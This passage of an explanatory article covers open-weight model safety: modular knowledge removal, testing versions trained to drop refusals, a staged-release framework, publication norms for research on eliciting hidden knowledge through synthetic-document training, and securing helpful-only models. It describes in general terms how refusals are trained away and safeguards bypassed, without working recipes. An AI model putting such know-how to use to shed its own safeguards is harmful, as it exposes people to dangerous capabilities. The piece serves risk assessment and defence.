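Among models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, larger ones fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed subjects. Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models still had more knowledge of those subjects in absolute terms. Their test of resistance to fine-tuning was also mild, at about half a million tokens. They measured how well the models predicted text, not what the models could help someone do. They have not worked out how to train a modular model to follow instructions.

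Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not used the method in any Claude model. It warns that some dangerous abilities may be too closely tied to general knowledge for any method to separate them. The method also protects an open-weight model only if the developer deletes the modules before release, and someone who stole the complete model would get all of its knowledge.

### Testing as if the refusals were gone

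None of these defences is reliable enough to replace testing. Before publishing a model's weights, a developer has to know what the model could do without its refusals, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

Testing only the version meant for release can badly understate what a model can do. On one biology test, OpenAI's gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI therefore also tested versions they had trained to comply and to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an expert attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. These versions still did worse overall than OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, they matched or slightly outperformed other open-weight models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss.

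The comparison probably exaggerates how much risk the release added, since the researchers did not give the other open-weight models the same extra training. But such an estimate can also be too low if a better elicitation method exists. If training on documents brought out knowledge that other methods missed, testers would have to include this training in their evaluations, and some models would turn out to be more dangerous than their developers had thought.

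Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) make this way of testing a general rule in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced group could make it do, and treating it as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a model behind a developer's controls. They also suggest releasing models in stages. Z.AI, the Chinese developer that helped write the framework, let selected security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model before publishing the weights.

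### Should researchers publish work on this method?

Most of the idea is already public, including Stastny's proposal and several papers on planting beliefs with synthetic documents. Attackers who have a model's weights have other options, so a paper showing that documents work would help them only slightly. It would be more helpful to developers who offer fine-tuning, because they would learn that checking customers' data for harmful content is not enough. Outside testers, who often can't get a developer's helpful-only model, might gain a way to make their own. A negative result would also be useful, with little risk.

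The case for restricting the work is stronger if the method turns out to do something the alternatives can't. It would be most valuable to testers, and most dangerous, when the answer is available only from the model. A finished set of documents would also be easy to copy and reuse. Developers could not withdraw it, and some might need months to adapt their fine-tuning services.

These arguments apply to different parts of the work, so researchers can publish some parts and withhold others. Wallace and colleagues described their training only in general terms and kept the modified weights private. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the dangerous text their filter had removed.

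A sensible policy for this method would be to publish the question, the controls, the compliance rates and the accuracy of the answers, but withhold the documents, the instructions for generating them and the trained models. If the method worked on a model that customers can fine-tune, the researchers should tell its developer before publishing. They could share more from experiments on invented hazards or political censorship, because the recovered answers would be harmless. But they should still withhold any documents that also weakened refusals of dangerous requests.

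### Keeping a model that does not refuse

A helpful-only model has legitimate uses in testing and research, but a leaked copy could do harm long after the research has ended. Tse and colleagues warn that once a skilled group removes a model's safeguards and shares the result, ordinary users can download it. Researchers who make a helpful-only version of an open-weight model should therefore not publish it, even if the original is free to download.

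Little published guidance covers looking after such models, so these precautions are mostly inferences. The weights need at least as much security as those of the developer's ordinary models. Only people with a specific need should have access, and the developer should record what they ask. The answers need protection too, since a test of dangerous capabilities can produce dangerous text. When the tests are over, the developer should delete copies that nobody needs.

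A system prompt telling the model to refuse is not an adequate safeguard, since most of the existing helpful-only models that Khursheed and colleagues tested did not follow one. Testers who give such a model tools should therefore run it on an isolated system.
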